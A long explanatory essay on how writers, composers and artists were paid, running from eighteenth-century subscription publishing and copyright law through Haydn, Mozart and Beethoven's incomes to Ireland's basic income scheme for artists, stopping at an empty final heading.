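Samuel Johnson's dictionary defined a patron as "commonly a wretch who supports with insolence, and is paid with flattery". Modern readers tend to agree, according to *Dryden and patronage* (2006). Many historians have thought that the patronage system was dying by 1750, but Griffin argues in *Literary patronage in England, 1650-1800* that it survived in altered forms throughout the century and was always in effect political.

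### Readers who paid in advance

Under subscription publishing, readers paid for a book before it existed. John Dryden's translation of Virgil (1697) had 101 subscribers, headed by Princess Anne, who paid five guineas each, and a larger group who paid two. A guinea was worth slightly more than a pound. According to *Paying for Poetry at the Turn of the Eighteenth Century*, the two-guinea subscribers included army officers, postmasters, doctors and clergymen. The article quotes a description of subscription as a chance "for lots of people to play cheaply at being patrons".

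Pope made a fortune by selling to subscribers. In March 1714 he agreed to translate Homer's *Iliad* in six volumes for the bookseller Bernard Lintot, who would pay him 200 guineas a volume, half of it in advance. Lintot would also give him 750 copies of each volume to sell to subscribers, and wait a month before selling any himself. Under the contract, Pope could expect £1,290 for the copyright and £4,837 from the subscribers' copies, according to the University of Rochester. That works out at six guineas for each subscriber's set.

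Pope eventually made about £5,000, enough to lease a villa at Twickenham. As late as 1800 a working man earned about £24 a year, so £5,000 was more than two hundred years' wages.

Pope ran the subscription himself. The Morgan has a receipt for George Bagnall's first instalment of two guineas, and Rauner Library (2009) describes another that Pope signed for the Duke of Argyll. Lintot bore much of the risk, since he paid Pope and supplied the free copies regardless of his own sales. Bently and Ginsburg write in *The Sole Right . . . Shall Return to the Authors* that the deal turned out badly for him and that he considered going to court to escape it.

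Dickinson College's *Pope, Alexander* notes that Pope prided himself on his freedom from patronage. Many of his subscribers were nobles who might otherwise have paid for a dedication, but he had hundreds of subscribers and did not depend on any one of them. The same is true today of writers with many online subscribers who each pay a small amount. Pope was less free to choose his work, and later said he had translated Homer purely because he needed money. Few other writers were famous enough to attract so many subscribers.

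### Johnson's Dictionary and his pension

In 1746 a group of booksellers agreed to pay Johnson £1,575 for a dictionary of English. He had to pay his assistants out of it, and the work took about nine years, so he had at most £175 a year.

Johnson also tried to find a patron, and dedicated his plan for the book to Lord Chesterfield in 1747. Chesterfield gave him a little money and then lost interest. Shortly before publication, Chesterfield wrote two magazine articles praising the Dictionary, which made it look as if he had been guiding the project, according to Harvard Library's *Dictionary Johnson*. Johnson replied with a furious letter, published as *Johnson's Letter to Chesterfield, 7 February 1755*, edited by Jack Lynch. He asked whether a patron was someone who watches a man struggling in the water and, once he has reached land, "encumbers him with help".

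The Dictionary did not make Johnson financially independent, though people have called his letter the modern author's declaration of independence. He had sold the Dictionary outright, and in 1756 he was arrested for a debt of less than £6.

In 1762 Samuel Johnson accepted a royal pension of £300 a year, although his Dictionary had described a pension as pay given to a state hireling for betraying his country. The prime minister, Lord Bute, assured him that the pension was for what he had already done. Johnson nonetheless wrote several pamphlets defending the government in the 1770s. By his death in 1784 he had received more than £6,000 from the pension, about four times what the booksellers had paid for the Dictionary.

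### The Statute of Anne

The first copyright act began as a petition from London booksellers in December 1709. They wanted Parliament to stop rivals from reprinting their books, and the original bill set no limit on how long their rights would last. *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (Deazley, 2008) describes how Parliament added limits. Whoever owned the rights to a book already in print, usually a bookseller, received 21 years. The author of a new book, or anyone who bought the rights, received 14 years. The House of Lords added a last clause that returned the right to the author for another 14 years if the author was still alive when the first term ended.

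Historians disagree about whom Parliament meant to help with the Statute of Anne. John Feather, a historian of publishing, thinks the act kept the trade in the hands of a few rich London firms. Deazley answers that it let anyone own a copyright and allowed imports of books in foreign languages. The act also let anyone who thought a book too expensive complain to the Archbishop of Canterbury, among others, who could lower the price.

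In practice, booksellers gained most at first. According to *The Transactional Origins of Authors' Copyright* (Curtin, 2016), the act changed their daily business very little, and almost twenty years passed before a living author, the playwright John Gay, sued under it. Authors usually sold their rights at once.

Bently and Ginsburg examined more than 300 documents between authors and publishers and found that a minority of authors kept their copyright, sold a single edition or shared the profits. The documents come mostly from writers whom later generations admired, so the sums below are probably higher than usual.

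| Writer and work | What the writer received |
|---|---|
| Eliza Haywood, *The History of British Theatre*, 1734 | £16 4s |
| Henry Fielding, *Joseph Andrews*, 1742 | £199 6s |
| Henry Fielding, *Tom Jones*, 1748 | £600 |
| Edward Gibbon, *Decline and Fall*, first edition, 1776 | £726 |
| Edward Gibbon, copyright of all six volumes, 1780 and 1787 | £8,000 |
| James Boswell, *Life of Johnson*, first edition, 1791 | £1,555 |

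Boswell kept his copyright, and one edition of his *Life of Johnson* earned him almost as much as Johnson had received for the Dictionary. But Boswell had inherited an estate, so he could afford a failure.

The clause returning copyright to authors helped very few of them. Most books had stopped selling after 14 years, and some authors had died. Fielding lived only 12 years after *Joseph Andrews* appeared. Other authors probably did not know about the clause, or had signed away the second term with the first, although lawyers disagreed for decades about whether they could. Pope, who knew about the clause, argued that his early poems had come back to him, partly because the bookseller had paid him only "a very trifling Sum" for them.

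### The end of perpetual copyright

As the first copyrights expired, London booksellers claimed that authors had an older, perpetual right under the common law, which the booksellers had bought. A court agreed in 1769, in a case about James Thomson's popular poem *The Seasons*. Alexander Donaldson, a Scottish bookseller who reprinted the poem, appealed to the House of Lords and won in 1774. Thomson had been dead for 26 years, so the dispute was about booksellers' income. Lord Camden warned that a perpetual right would leave all learning "locked up in the hands of the Tonsons and the Lintots", according to Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)*. The booksellers asked for another 14 years as compensation, but their bill never passed the Lords.

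Living writers probably lost little from the ruling. If a book sold steadily for ever and interest rates were 5%, sales after the first 28 years would account for about a quarter of its value at publication. Few books sell that steadily, so a sensible bookseller would have paid very little for the later years. *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship* (MacGarvie and Moser, 2015) cites a study of 93 payments to Scottish authors between 1746 and 1800, which found that payments rose regardless of the ruling.

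### What novelists earned from 1800 to 1829

In 1814 Parliament extended copyright to 28 years or the author's lifetime, whichever was longer. MacGarvie and Moser used publishers' ledgers and letters to find what 105 authors received for 207 works of fiction before and after the change. Most of the works came from Longman, a large London firm.

Publishers paid writers mainly by buying the copyright or by sharing the profits. In 1806 Longman bought the copyright of Amelia Opie's *Simple Tales* for £400 and took the whole risk. For her *Tales of Real Life* (1813) it paid the costs and then split the profits equally with her. The firm printed 2,000 copies and sold 1,693 of them by January 1814, for £973. Opie's half of the profit was £272 by then and £413 by 1834, so she earned about as much as she had from *Simple Tales*, but over two decades.

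The table converts all payments to the value of money in 1800. "Scott" is Sir Walter Scott, the best-selling novelist of the period.

| Payment per title | 1800–1814 | 1815–1829 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all titles | £164 | £494 | +202% |
| Mean without Scott | £155 | £248 | +60% |
| Median without Scott | £83 | £132 | +59% |
| Median lump sum without Scott | £111 | £305 | +176% |
| Median for titles with profit-sharing only | £48 | £46 | −2% |

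Payments rose, but MacGarvie and Moser say their findings are descriptive and cannot show that longer copyright caused the increase. They had no comparison group of novelists unaffected by the act.

The copyright extension seems too small to explain why lump sums nearly tripled. The typical author in the data was 43 when a book came out and could expect to live about 29 more years, so the lifetime term added roughly one year to the old maximum of 28. The gain was larger for authors who died early, whose publishers now had 28 years instead of 14. But even if every copyright had doubled from 14 years to 28, a book with steady sales would have become only about 50% more valuable at 5% interest. Most novels would have gained less, because they sold mainly in their first year, as Opie's did.

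Part of the increase comes from falling prices. By the study's conversions, a £100 fee was worth £87 in 1814 and £109 in 1829, a rise of a quarter. Publishers may also have paid more because Scott had shown how well a novel could sell.

The evidence that longer copyright made books more expensive is stronger. In a separate study with Xing Li, MacGarvie and Moser used difference-in-differences to compare books by dead authors, whose copyright the act lengthened most, with other books. Prices rose substantially for books whose copyright became longer.

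Scott's fifteen novels after 1814 earned him an average of £2,571 each. He received about 55% of what publishers paid for the 142 titles from those years. He also owned a share of the firm that printed his books. After it and his main publisher failed in 1826, he spent the rest of his life writing to pay off the debts.

Other novelists could rarely live on their books. At £132 a title, a novelist who published a book every two years earned £66 a year, less than twice a working man's wage. Two-thirds of the authors appear in the data only once, although some may also have written for other firms. The study leaves out ten Longman novels that lost money and paid their authors nothing, so the real averages were slightly lower.

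### A new dependence

In 1762 the novelist Oliver Goldsmith wrote that English poets no longer depended on people of high rank, because the public was now their patron, and a generous one. Other writers thought booksellers had taken the patrons' place. In 1791 the magazine *The Bee* complained that authors were "subjected to a new dependence".

Booksellers chose which books to print and usually set the terms. In 1827 Longman told the novelist Anna Bray that her last book had not sold well enough for the firm to buy the next one, but offered to share the profits. She earned £26 from the first book and £15 from the second. Longman had plenty of other manuscripts, and an author with an unsold one had few other firms to try.

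Booksellers also had more influence over the law. In 1813 a parliamentary committee on copyright heard from five booksellers, three printers, a clergyman and a lawyer who represented booksellers. The lawyer said that authors would gain nothing from a second term that they could not sell in advance. The 1814 act lengthened copyright but abolished the clause that returned it to authors, so those who had already permanently sold their rights gained nothing from the extra years.

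Sangster (2012), in *Living as an Author in the Romantic Period*, finds that authorship was not yet a solid profession in the early nineteenth century. He says in K-SAA's *Matthew Sangster on Living as an Author in the Romantic Period* that print runs were mostly too small to provide a living. In his later book, described in Enfilade's *New Book* (2021), he argues that the most tangible benefits of being an author were social.

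The poet Robert Southey received £160 a year from his friend Charles Wynn, a member of Parliament, until 1807, when the government gave him a pension instead. In 1813 Southey complained to Wynn that booksellers' customs had kept him from recovering the rights to his early poems. Wynn proposed a clause to help authors, without success. A few months after his complaint, Southey became poet laureate, with a salary from the king.

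## Composers at court and as freelancers, from Haydn to Beethoven

A composer of symphonies needed an orchestra, and in eighteenth-century Austria the orchestra usually belonged to a nobleman. Most composers therefore took a salaried post at a court or a church. Joseph Haydn held such a post for decades, and Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart gave his up. Ludwig van Beethoven persuaded three noblemen to pay him even though he held no post.

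All three earned Austrian florins, silver coins worth 60 kreuzer each. A gold ducat was worth about four and a half florins. A mason near Vienna earned 27 kreuzer a day in 1761, or about 113 florins for 250 days' work.

### Haydn's two contracts

In May 1761 Haydn, then 29, became deputy music director to Prince Paul Anton Esterházy, whose family was one of the richest in the Habsburg lands. His contract gave him 400 florins a year, board and a uniform. He had to appear in the prince's antechamber before and after midday to ask whether the prince wanted music. He also trained the singers, looked after the instruments and was responsible for the other musicians' behaviour.

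The prince had the sole use of everything Haydn wrote. Haydn could not give his works to anyone else, let anyone copy them, or compose for another client without permission, according to the contract text in Schweitzer Online's *Eisenstadt*. From 1764 publishers in Paris, and later in Amsterdam, Berlin and London, printed his music from unauthorised copies, according to joseph-haydn.art's *Chronicle*. In practice the ban mostly hurt Haydn, who earned nothing from these editions.

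The prince also chose much of the music. Paul Anton's brother Nicolaus, who succeeded him in 1762, played the baryton, a bowed instrument that few other people owned. In 1765 he told Haydn to write more for it, and over the next ten years Haydn composed 126 trios with a baryton part. From 1776 Haydn also had to rehearse and direct operas, which the prince's company performed two or three times a week at his country palace, Eszterháza.

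In return Haydn had an orchestra, which grew to 25 players by 1780, and steadily better pay. *Haydn and Eighteenth-Century Patronage in Austria and Hungary* (Landon, 1983) describes receipts for a secret extra salary of 200 florins a year. Paul Anton probably kept it secret so that the elderly music director, Gregor Werner, would not learn that his deputy earned more than he did. By 1775 Haydn's salary and payments in kind came to 962 florins, the third-highest pay at the court, after the estate director's and the physician's. When fires damaged his house in 1768 and 1776, the prince paid 750 florins for the repairs, according to *Joseph Haydn and Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart* (Baumert, 2023).

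The prince was less generous to people he could replace more easily. Anton Adolph, who copied out the orchestra's music, earned 12 florins a month, from which he paid for his lodgings, firewood, candles and ink. He petitioned the prince twice for more, got nothing and ran away in 1764.

Patrons granted pensions at their own discretion. In February 1779 Haydn wrote to a Viennese musicians' pension society that even the lowest-ranking Esterházy staff had received adequate pensions. But the widow of Joseph Dietzl, a singer and schoolmaster who served the family from 1753 until his death in 1777, had asked for one because she was in debt and could no longer see well enough to work. Landon found that the answer written on her petition was "nihil" (Latin for "nothing").

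Under a new contract in 1779, Haydn still had to perform wherever and whenever the prince commanded, as the blog post *… 1 pig, firewood, and forage for two horses* (2013) shows, but he was no longer barred from selling his work to others. In April 1780 the Viennese firm Artaria published six of his piano sonatas, and in 1784 he agreed to write it six string quartets for 300 florins. A Paris concert society paid him 25 louis d'or for each of six symphonies, according to notes by the record label Brilliant Classics. At about nine florins to the louis d'or, the six symphonies brought him about 1,350 florins, more than a year's pay at Eszterháza.

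Austria had no copyright law like Britain's Statute of Anne, so Haydn could earn more by selling the same piece several times than by relying on one publisher. He sold one set of three symphonies to firms in Vienna, Paris and London. The publishers' claims sometimes conflicted, and in 1791 Haydn had to testify in a lawsuit between two London firms over his music.

Nicolaus died in 1790 and left Haydn a pension of 1,000 florins a year. The next prince, Anton, dismissed the opera company and the orchestra and later kept only a wind band. Haydn went to London, where a single benefit concert earned him £350, or about 3,400 florins. He still held his Esterházy title, and when Anton refused to extend his leave, Haydn stayed in London anyway. This was less risky for him than for most freelancers, since the pension alone was about nine times a mason's wages.

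### Mozart's income in Vienna

Mozart worked for the Archbishop of Salzburg and from 1779 was his court organist, at 450 florins a year. The archbishop limited his travel, and Mozart wanted to perform for larger audiences. They quarrelled during a stay in Vienna in 1781, and one of the archbishop's officials ended the argument by kicking Mozart out of the room. Baumert thinks the real reason for the break was money. Mozart had assured his father that he could earn about 2,000 florins a year in Vienna with one grand concert and four pupils.

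Mozart's letters show how he earned money as a freelancer. In January 1782 he had three pupils, who together paid him 81 florins a month. He had started charging by the month because pupils who paid for twelve lessons at a time kept cancelling. In March 1784, 174 subscribers each paid six florins for a series of three concerts, which brought in 1,044 florins before costs. He also sold work for single payments. Artaria paid him 100 ducats, or 450 florins, for six quartets that he dedicated to Haydn, and the court theatre paid him the same amount for *The Marriage of Figaro*. Other theatres could stage the opera without paying him.

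Historians disagree about how much Mozart earned in Vienna. *On the economics of musical composition in Mozart's Vienna* (Baumol and Baumol, 1994) estimates that he averaged about 2,500 florins a year there. Playbill's *Documents Reveal Mozart to Be Top Wage Earner* reports a later estimate of about 10,000 florins a year between 1784 and 1787, based on documents in Austrian archives.

Good and bad years cannot explain the whole difference between the estimates of Mozart's income. Three years at 10,000 florins would come to 30,000, more than the 25,000 that the lower estimate implies for his whole decade in Vienna. To earn 10,000 florins in a year, he would also have needed the income from nearly ten concert series like that of 1784. The lower estimate seems more likely, and it is still very high compared with what other musicians earned.

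| Person and work | Florins a year |
|---|---|
| Mason, 250 days' work, 1761 | 113 |
| Esterházy music copyist, 1763 | 144 |
| Player in the Esterházy orchestra, 1761 | 240 |
| Mozart, organist in Salzburg, 1779 | 450 |
| Haydn, with payments in kind, 1775 | 962 |
| Mozart in Vienna, average (Baumol and Baumol) | 2,500 |

Mozart had expenses that Haydn did not. The Esterházys supplied Haydn's uniform, wine and firewood, whereas Mozart had to rent rooms and buy clothes suitable for teaching and playing for wealthy people. His income could also fall quickly. In 1788 Austria went to war with the Ottoman Empire, and higher taxes and prices left the Viennese with less to spend. Mozart offered another concert series in July 1789, and after two weeks he had one subscriber.

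By then Mozart had some protection. In December 1787 the emperor had made him a court composer at 800 florins a year, with light duties. On the Baumols' estimate, that was about a third of his average income, and it would have been a much larger share in a bad year.

### Beethoven's annuity

Beethoven also wanted a regular income. In 1800 Prince Lichnowsky, an admirer, began paying him 600 florins a year until he found a suitable post. In 1807 Beethoven asked the court theatre for 2,400 florins a year, twice what its music director, Antonio Salieri, earned, and the theatre turned him down. In 1808 Napoleon's brother Jérôme, the king of Westphalia, offered him 600 ducats a year to direct the music at his court in Kassel, and Beethoven made sure people in Vienna heard about the offer.

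*Beethoven's capital*, an online exhibition by the Beethoven-Haus museum in Bonn, reproduces the agreement that kept Beethoven in Austria. On 1 March 1809 three noblemen promised him 4,000 florins a year. Prince Kinsky would pay 1,800, Archduke Rudolph 1,500 and Prince Lobkowitz 700. They would pay for life, or until he found a post with an equal salary. In exchange Beethoven had to live in Vienna or another Austrian city and get their consent before travelling. He did not have to compose anything. The signatories wrote that a person can create great works only when free of worries, an argument that supporters of basic incomes for artists still make.

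The sum was more than twice what a single middle-class man in Vienna needed in 1809. But the agreement promised paper money, which the government was printing in huge amounts to pay for its wars against Napoleon. The table shows what the full annuity was worth in silver florins.

| Date | Promised in paper florins | Worth in silver florins |
|---|---|---|
| March 1809 | 4,000 | 1,620 |
| August 1810 | 4,000 | 890 |
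| December 1810 | 4,000 | 416 |
| June 1815 | 3,400 | about 850 |
| About 1820 | 3,400 | 1,360 |

In 1811 the government replaced the old notes with new ones at a fifth of their face value. It converted payments under existing contracts at a rate based on the date of signing, which cut Beethoven's 4,000 florins to about 1,613 in the new notes. He asked his patrons to ignore the rule and pay the full 4,000 florins in new notes. According to Beethoven, all three agreed, but only Rudolph paid that amount.

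Lobkowitz, deep in debt, stopped paying in September 1811 and lost control of his property. Kinsky died after a riding accident in November 1812, before settling the matter, and his widow could not decide it without approval from the authority supervising the estate. Beethoven went to court over both shares. By 1815 he had won all of Lobkowitz's 700 florins and 1,200 of Kinsky's 1,800. With Rudolph's share, this gave him 3,400 florins a year. But the new notes had also lost value. In 1816 and 1817 a middle-class man needed about 3,750 florins a year, more than the whole annuity.

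Beethoven's patrons bore the risk that he would compose slowly, but he bore the risk of inflation. Payments in firewood, wine and candles had protected Haydn from rising prices, as payments in grain had protected Mantegna in fifteenth-century Mantua. Beethoven tried to protect himself by asking publishers for silver. When the Leipzig firm Breitkopf & Härtel sent him 250 florins in paper, he asked it to take the notes back and pay in coin.

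Publishers' fees were Beethoven's largest source of income, partly because deafness had ended his career as a pianist. Like Haydn, he sold the same work separately in different countries, but he asked the publishers to bring it out on the same day so that none of them undercut the others. Schott, a publisher in Mainz, paid him 1,000 silver florins for his *Missa Solemnis*. He also still sold to courts, and before the mass appeared in print, he offered handwritten copies to 28 of them at 50 ducats each. Ten bought one, which earned him another 1,650 florins after costs. Concerts were less reliable. After 1800 he gave only eight for his own benefit in Vienna, and four of them made money.

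### How slowly freelancing replaced salaried posts

The economist Scherer (2001), in *The Evolution of Free-Lance Music Composition, 1650–1900*, shows that there were many freelance composers before Mozart, whom some writers have called the first true one. He started with every composer born between 1650 and 1849 whose music appeared in a 1996 catalogue of recordings, and found usable biographies of 645. He recorded how each had made a living, counting as freelancers only those who regularly composed for fees from publishers or opera promoters, or for concerts that they hoped would pay. By this test 286 composers, or 44%, did some freelance composing, and 186 of them did it as a main occupation.

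Most of the early freelancers wrote operas. Italian opera houses were often businesses, run by impresarios who commissioned new works for a fixed fee. Among composers who finished fewer than two operas, only 7 of the 94 born between 1650 and 1699 did a significant amount of freelance composing, compared with 50 of the 101 born between 1800 and 1849. Scherer also scored each composer's freelancing from 0 to 3, and estimated that writing at least two operas raised the score by about as much as being born 190 years later.

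The change to freelancing therefore took about two centuries, and even at the end only about half of the composers outside opera had made it. The Napoleonic wars disrupted many noble courts, and posts there became much rarer for composers born after 1800. Freelancing replaced some of these posts, but a growing number of composers took salaried jobs as conservatory teachers or directors of private orchestras, and a few, such as Johann Strauss the elder, ran businesses with about 200 musicians.

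Composers who promoted their own operas took the greatest risks. Antonio Vivaldi organised an opera season in Ferrara in the 1730s that left him with disputed debts of 60 times his yearly salary at a Venetian girls' school. He died poor in Vienna in 1741. George Frideric Handel came close to ruin in London more than once, but the British royal family paid him £600 a year, about 20 times what a building craftsman earned. He left nearly £20,000 when he died.

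Scherer's sample contains only composers whose music people still recorded in 1996, so it leaves out nearly all the ordinary church organists and court musicians who also composed. It may also exaggerate early freelancing, because a freelancer's printed music had a better chance of surviving than manuscripts a prince kept for his own use. If so, the real shift towards freelancing was larger than he measured.

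### Copyright for Italian operas

An Italian opera composer in the 1790s usually earned a single fee for a new work, so he had to keep writing. Copyright gave him a chance to earn from later performances too, and a reason to write operas that theatres would revive. France brought its copyright law to Lombardy and Venetia in 1801, according to NBER (2020), an American economics institute, while the other Italian states still had none. Giorcelli and Moser used this difference in *Copyrights and Creativity* (2020) to test whether copyright leads to more and better work.

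An early summary, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, describes data on 2,598 operas that opened in eight states between 1770 and 1900. The number of new operas rose significantly in the states with copyright relative to the others. Quality also rose, whether measured by an opera's success at the time or by how long theatres kept performing it. Evidence that longer copyright had any further effect was much weaker, which fits the low value British booksellers placed on sales far in the future.

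French rule brought other reforms besides copyright. The comparison can separate copyright from some of them, because France later took over other Italian states and gave them its civil code without a copyright law. But Milan, the main city of Lombardy, also became the capital of Napoleon's Italian Republic in 1802, and the officials who moved there would have wanted opera with or without copyright. In addition, Austria ruled Venice from 1798 to 1806. If copyright reached the city only after that, the study probably understates its effect there.

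Some of the new operas may also have come from elsewhere in Italy. If a composer premiered one opera a year in Milan instead of Naples, the gap between the two cities would widen by two operas a year, but Italy as a whole would gain none.

The number of operas is also a poor guide to composers' incomes, because a composer with good royalties can afford to write less. Giuseppe Verdi wrote 18 operas between 1839 and 1853, when he was working from one commission to the next. Over the next forty years, as royalties helped make him rich, he wrote eight new ones.

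## Public income and paying fans: Ireland's scheme and Patreon

In 2022 the Irish government began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week, whatever kind of art they made and whether or not it sold. Like the noblemen who paid Beethoven's annuity, the government wanted to free artists from worrying about money, but it chose the artists by lottery. On Patreon, an American website, the patrons are fans who each pay a few dollars a month.

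### The Irish pilot

An Irish government taskforce set up during the pandemic recommended a basic income for the arts. According to the government's *Groundbreaking Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme grants awarded*, more than 9,000 people applied and over 8,200 qualified. The 2,000 recipients included 707 visual artists, 584 musicians and 184 writers. A control group of about 1,000 unsuccessful applicants filled in the same surveys for €650 a year, according to *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025) by BIEN, a network that promotes basic incomes. The recipients got €16,900 a year before tax until February 2026, after a six-month extension.

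Recipients were chosen at random, so later differences between the two groups are unlikely to reflect talent or ambition. The table combines results from a cost-benefit analysis, RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*, and the Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts*, which summarises the scheme's first two years.

| Outcome | Effect of the payment |
|---|---|
| Creative work | 11 more hours a week |
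| Work outside the arts | over 3 fewer hours a week |
| Income from art | over €500 more a month |
| Spending on art | €333 more a month |
| Income from other work | about €280 less a month |
| Welfare payments | €100 less a month |

Recipients were also less likely to be anxious or depressed. *The Case for the Basic Income for the Arts* (2025), a paper by the Irish artists' union Praxis, reports that about half of artists without the payment lived in "enforced deprivation", compared with 30% of recipients and 15.7% of the general population. Enforced deprivation means going without at least two of eleven basic items.

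The payment did not make art profitable. An artist who earned €500 more from art, spent €333 more on making it, lost €280 from other jobs and received €100 less in welfare was €213 a month worse off before counting the payment of about €1,410 a month. Recipients used part of the money to spend more hours on creative work and fewer on other jobs. The extra creative hours brought in roughly €10 each, while the hours they gave up had paid around €20. This fits the economists' view that artists take other jobs mainly to pay for their art.

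The payment had no effect on how much unpaid arts work recipients did or on what they charged for commissions. A guaranteed income makes it easier for an artist to refuse a badly paid commission, but also easier to accept one. Either nobody changed their fees or the two effects cancelled out.

Some doubts remain despite the lottery. Recipients reported their own hours and feelings, and they knew that good results would help the scheme survive. Praxis notes that the control group's situation worsened in the first two years, and that its members had less time for art. Rising living costs could explain that, but recipients with more free time may also have taken some exhibitions and concerts that would have gone to other artists. In that case, the comparison overstates how much the arts as a whole gained.

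### A return of €1.39

In 2025 the Irish government published a cost-benefit analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics, which found that each euro of public money produced €1.39 in benefits to society. The yearly figures in the government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* are in 2025 prices and add up as follows.

| 2021–2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Total cost of the pilot | 114.3 |
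| Tax recovered | −35.7 |
| Savings on welfare | −6.5 |
| **Net cost** | **72.0** |
| Better wellbeing of recipients | 79.9 |
| Value to audiences | 16.9 |
| Extra income from art | 21.8 |
| Lost income from other work | −19.2 |
| Tax on the change in income | 0.9 |
| **Total benefits** | **100.4** |

Four-fifths of the pilot's estimated benefits come from the value that the consultants put on recipients' wellbeing, about €13,300 per artist per year. Without it, the pilot would return 28 cents for each euro. Wellbeing has no market price, so the conclusion depends on this estimate, though the pilot would still break even if the true value were up to 35% lower.

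The free-market Adam Smith Institute attacks this part of the calculation in *That Irish basic income for artists did not work, no*. It argues that people naturally feel better when they receive free money, and that this does not justify taxing others who have no interest in the artists' work. The wellbeing gains are real, and large because many of the artists were poor, but poor cleaners would presumably also feel better with €325 a week. The argument for paying artists in particular has to rest on the art, for which the analysis counts only €16.9 million, its estimate of what audiences would pay for the extra cultural activity. That estimate may be too low, since a novel started in 2023 could find readers for decades.

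The consultants found that recipients were 38 percentage points less likely to receive jobseekers' payments, but the savings on welfare covered only about 6% of the pilot's cost. Tax recovered another 31%, which left the state paying about €12,000 a year for each artist. These figures are inconsistent with a claim by Malcolm Noonan, a senator for the Green Party, which introduced the pilot. He told Gript, an Irish news site, that it was largely "cost-neutral" because recipients would otherwise have claimed unemployment benefits.

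### The 2026 scheme

The government called the successor permanent, but no artist has a permanent place on it.

| | Pilot | 2026–2029 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | over 9,000 | over 10,000 |
| Places | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Weekly payment | €325 | €325 |
| Length | three and a half years | three years |
| Evidence required | two proofs, mostly from the last five years | three proofs, mostly from the last three years |
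| Places for recent graduates | up to 200 | up to 100 |

Recipients cannot take part in the next round, so that other artists get a turn. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* require them to prove every year that they are still working as artists, and those who can't may have to repay the money. The scheme ends with a three-month tapering-off period, according to the Irish government's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme*.

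A full year of payments will cost €34.4 million in 2027 (Casey, 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*). The weekly payment has not risen since 2022. Praxis calculated that it would need to be €375 in 2026 to keep up with inflation, so recipients now get about 13% less in real terms than the first group did at the start. Artists in the pilot had already said they could not live on the payment alone.

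The scheme started slowly. Loughlin (2026) reports in *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’* that the government had accepted just 780 people by mid-October and about 450 more a month later. By early December it had chosen 1,247, according to Baker's *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts* (2026). It will fill the remaining places once it has dealt with the appeals. Of the 166 rejected applicants who appealed, 150 had already lost. Unsuccessful applicants called the process "maddening" and lacking in transparency, according to the Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026). Payments are backdated to September 2026, but that doesn't help artists pay rent that is due before the money arrives.

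### Who counts as an artist

Unlike a prince hiring a painter, a government that promises every artist an equal chance has to define who counts as an artist and apply that definition to thousands of strangers.

The pilot used the legal definition of the arts, which covers any "creative or interpretative expression" and names fields such as literature, music, film and architecture. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Pilot Scheme* (2022) lists the eligible occupations. Novelists, illustrators, comedians and stage make-up designers could apply. Potters, furniture makers, fashion designers, translators, biographers and wedding photographers could not, unless they also had a separate practice in an eligible field. The rules also excluded journalism and writing for advertising. The scheme therefore left out copywriters and translators, whose clients have been among the quickest to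 switch to generative models, but a commercial illustrator who lost commissions to AI could qualify.

Praxis wants craftspeople and designers included because their incomes are as unstable as painters'. The counterargument is that while there are only 2,000 places, every added occupation lowers everyone else's odds of getting one.

Eligibility depends as much on the evidence an applicant provides as on the list of occupations. In the pilot, a website, a portfolio or two rejected grant applications could count as proof of an artistic practice. In 2026 the government stopped accepting portfolios and invoices. According to the Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026), people who paint in their spare time and sell at local markets, or who are drafting a first book, are not eligible. Acceptable proof includes an Arts Council grant, a contract with a gallery, a published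 review and a tax return that shows income from art.

Many of these proofs require someone else to have already chosen the artist, so curators still influence who enters the draw, though they no longer decide who gets the money. Some proofs don't require this, such as a receipt for studio rent or a tax return showing any amount of income. Still, an artist whom no institution has recognised will find it harder to collect three documents than one with a gallery. US census data on artists have a similar bias. *Basic Income for Artists Programs* compared them with more than 20,000 applications to a guaranteed income programme for artists in New York and found that the census under-represented artists from marginalised communities and those whose work was less commercial.

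Applicants may not use AI to fill in the form or produce their supporting evidence, but the rule does not cover the use of AI in their artistic work.

### A lottery instead of a patron

A patron who chooses an artist also influences the work, because the artist wants to be chosen again. Mantegna, for example, designed a flask when the Gonzagas asked for one. An artist in Ireland's scheme gains nothing by pleasing the minister, because the draw is anonymous and the payment does not depend on finishing any work.

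The disadvantage of a lottery is that it cannot direct money to the best artists or the poorest. RTÉ reports that in a public consultation with 17,000 responses, 47% wanted the government to select artists by economic need, 37.5% by track record or merit, and only 14% at random.

Choosing by merit would not obviously help more people. In one round of Arts Council bursaries in 2024, judges funded 261 of 1,156 applicants, or 22.6%. In the pilot, 24% of eligible applicants got a place, and nobody had to spend weeks on a proposal. Choosing by need is difficult because artists' incomes vary so much from year to year. A playwright who earned €40,000 last year from one successful production may earn €6,000 this year. A means test also reduces the reward for earning more, which would work against the aim of helping artists build careers.

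The payment is not means-tested, but it can reduce a recipient's welfare payments because the government treats it as income from self-employment. For an artist on Disability Allowance, the first €165 a week of this income is ignored and half of the next €160 is counted, so the allowance falls by about €80 a week. The artist gains €245 a week before tax, compared with €325 for a recipient with no welfare payments.

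Nobody has an exact count of Ireland's artists, but the applications set an upper limit on the share the scheme can reach. The pilot paid about a quarter of eligible applicants, and must have paid a smaller share of all artists, since some did not apply. The 2026 scheme had more than 10,000 applicants and will reach at most one in five of them, though a larger share of those found eligible. Two rounds would reach 4,000 people.

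Praxis wants the government to pay every eligible artist for as long as they work. For the 8,206 people who qualified in 2022, that would cost about €139 million a year before tax and welfare savings, four times the present budget. More people would probably apply if a place were certain. Praxis suggests paying for it with progressive taxes, which would take the money back from artists with high incomes. Raising taxes could be politically difficult. In Finland, support for a basic income dropped significantly when people learned how much taxes would have to rise, according to King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists*.

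The union also objects to the lottery because it divides artists into two groups. A cellist who receives the payment can accept a lower concert fee than a colleague who doesn't. The pilot did not change the price of commissions, but recipients had time to practise that unsuccessful applicants spent in other jobs.

### Patronage in small amounts

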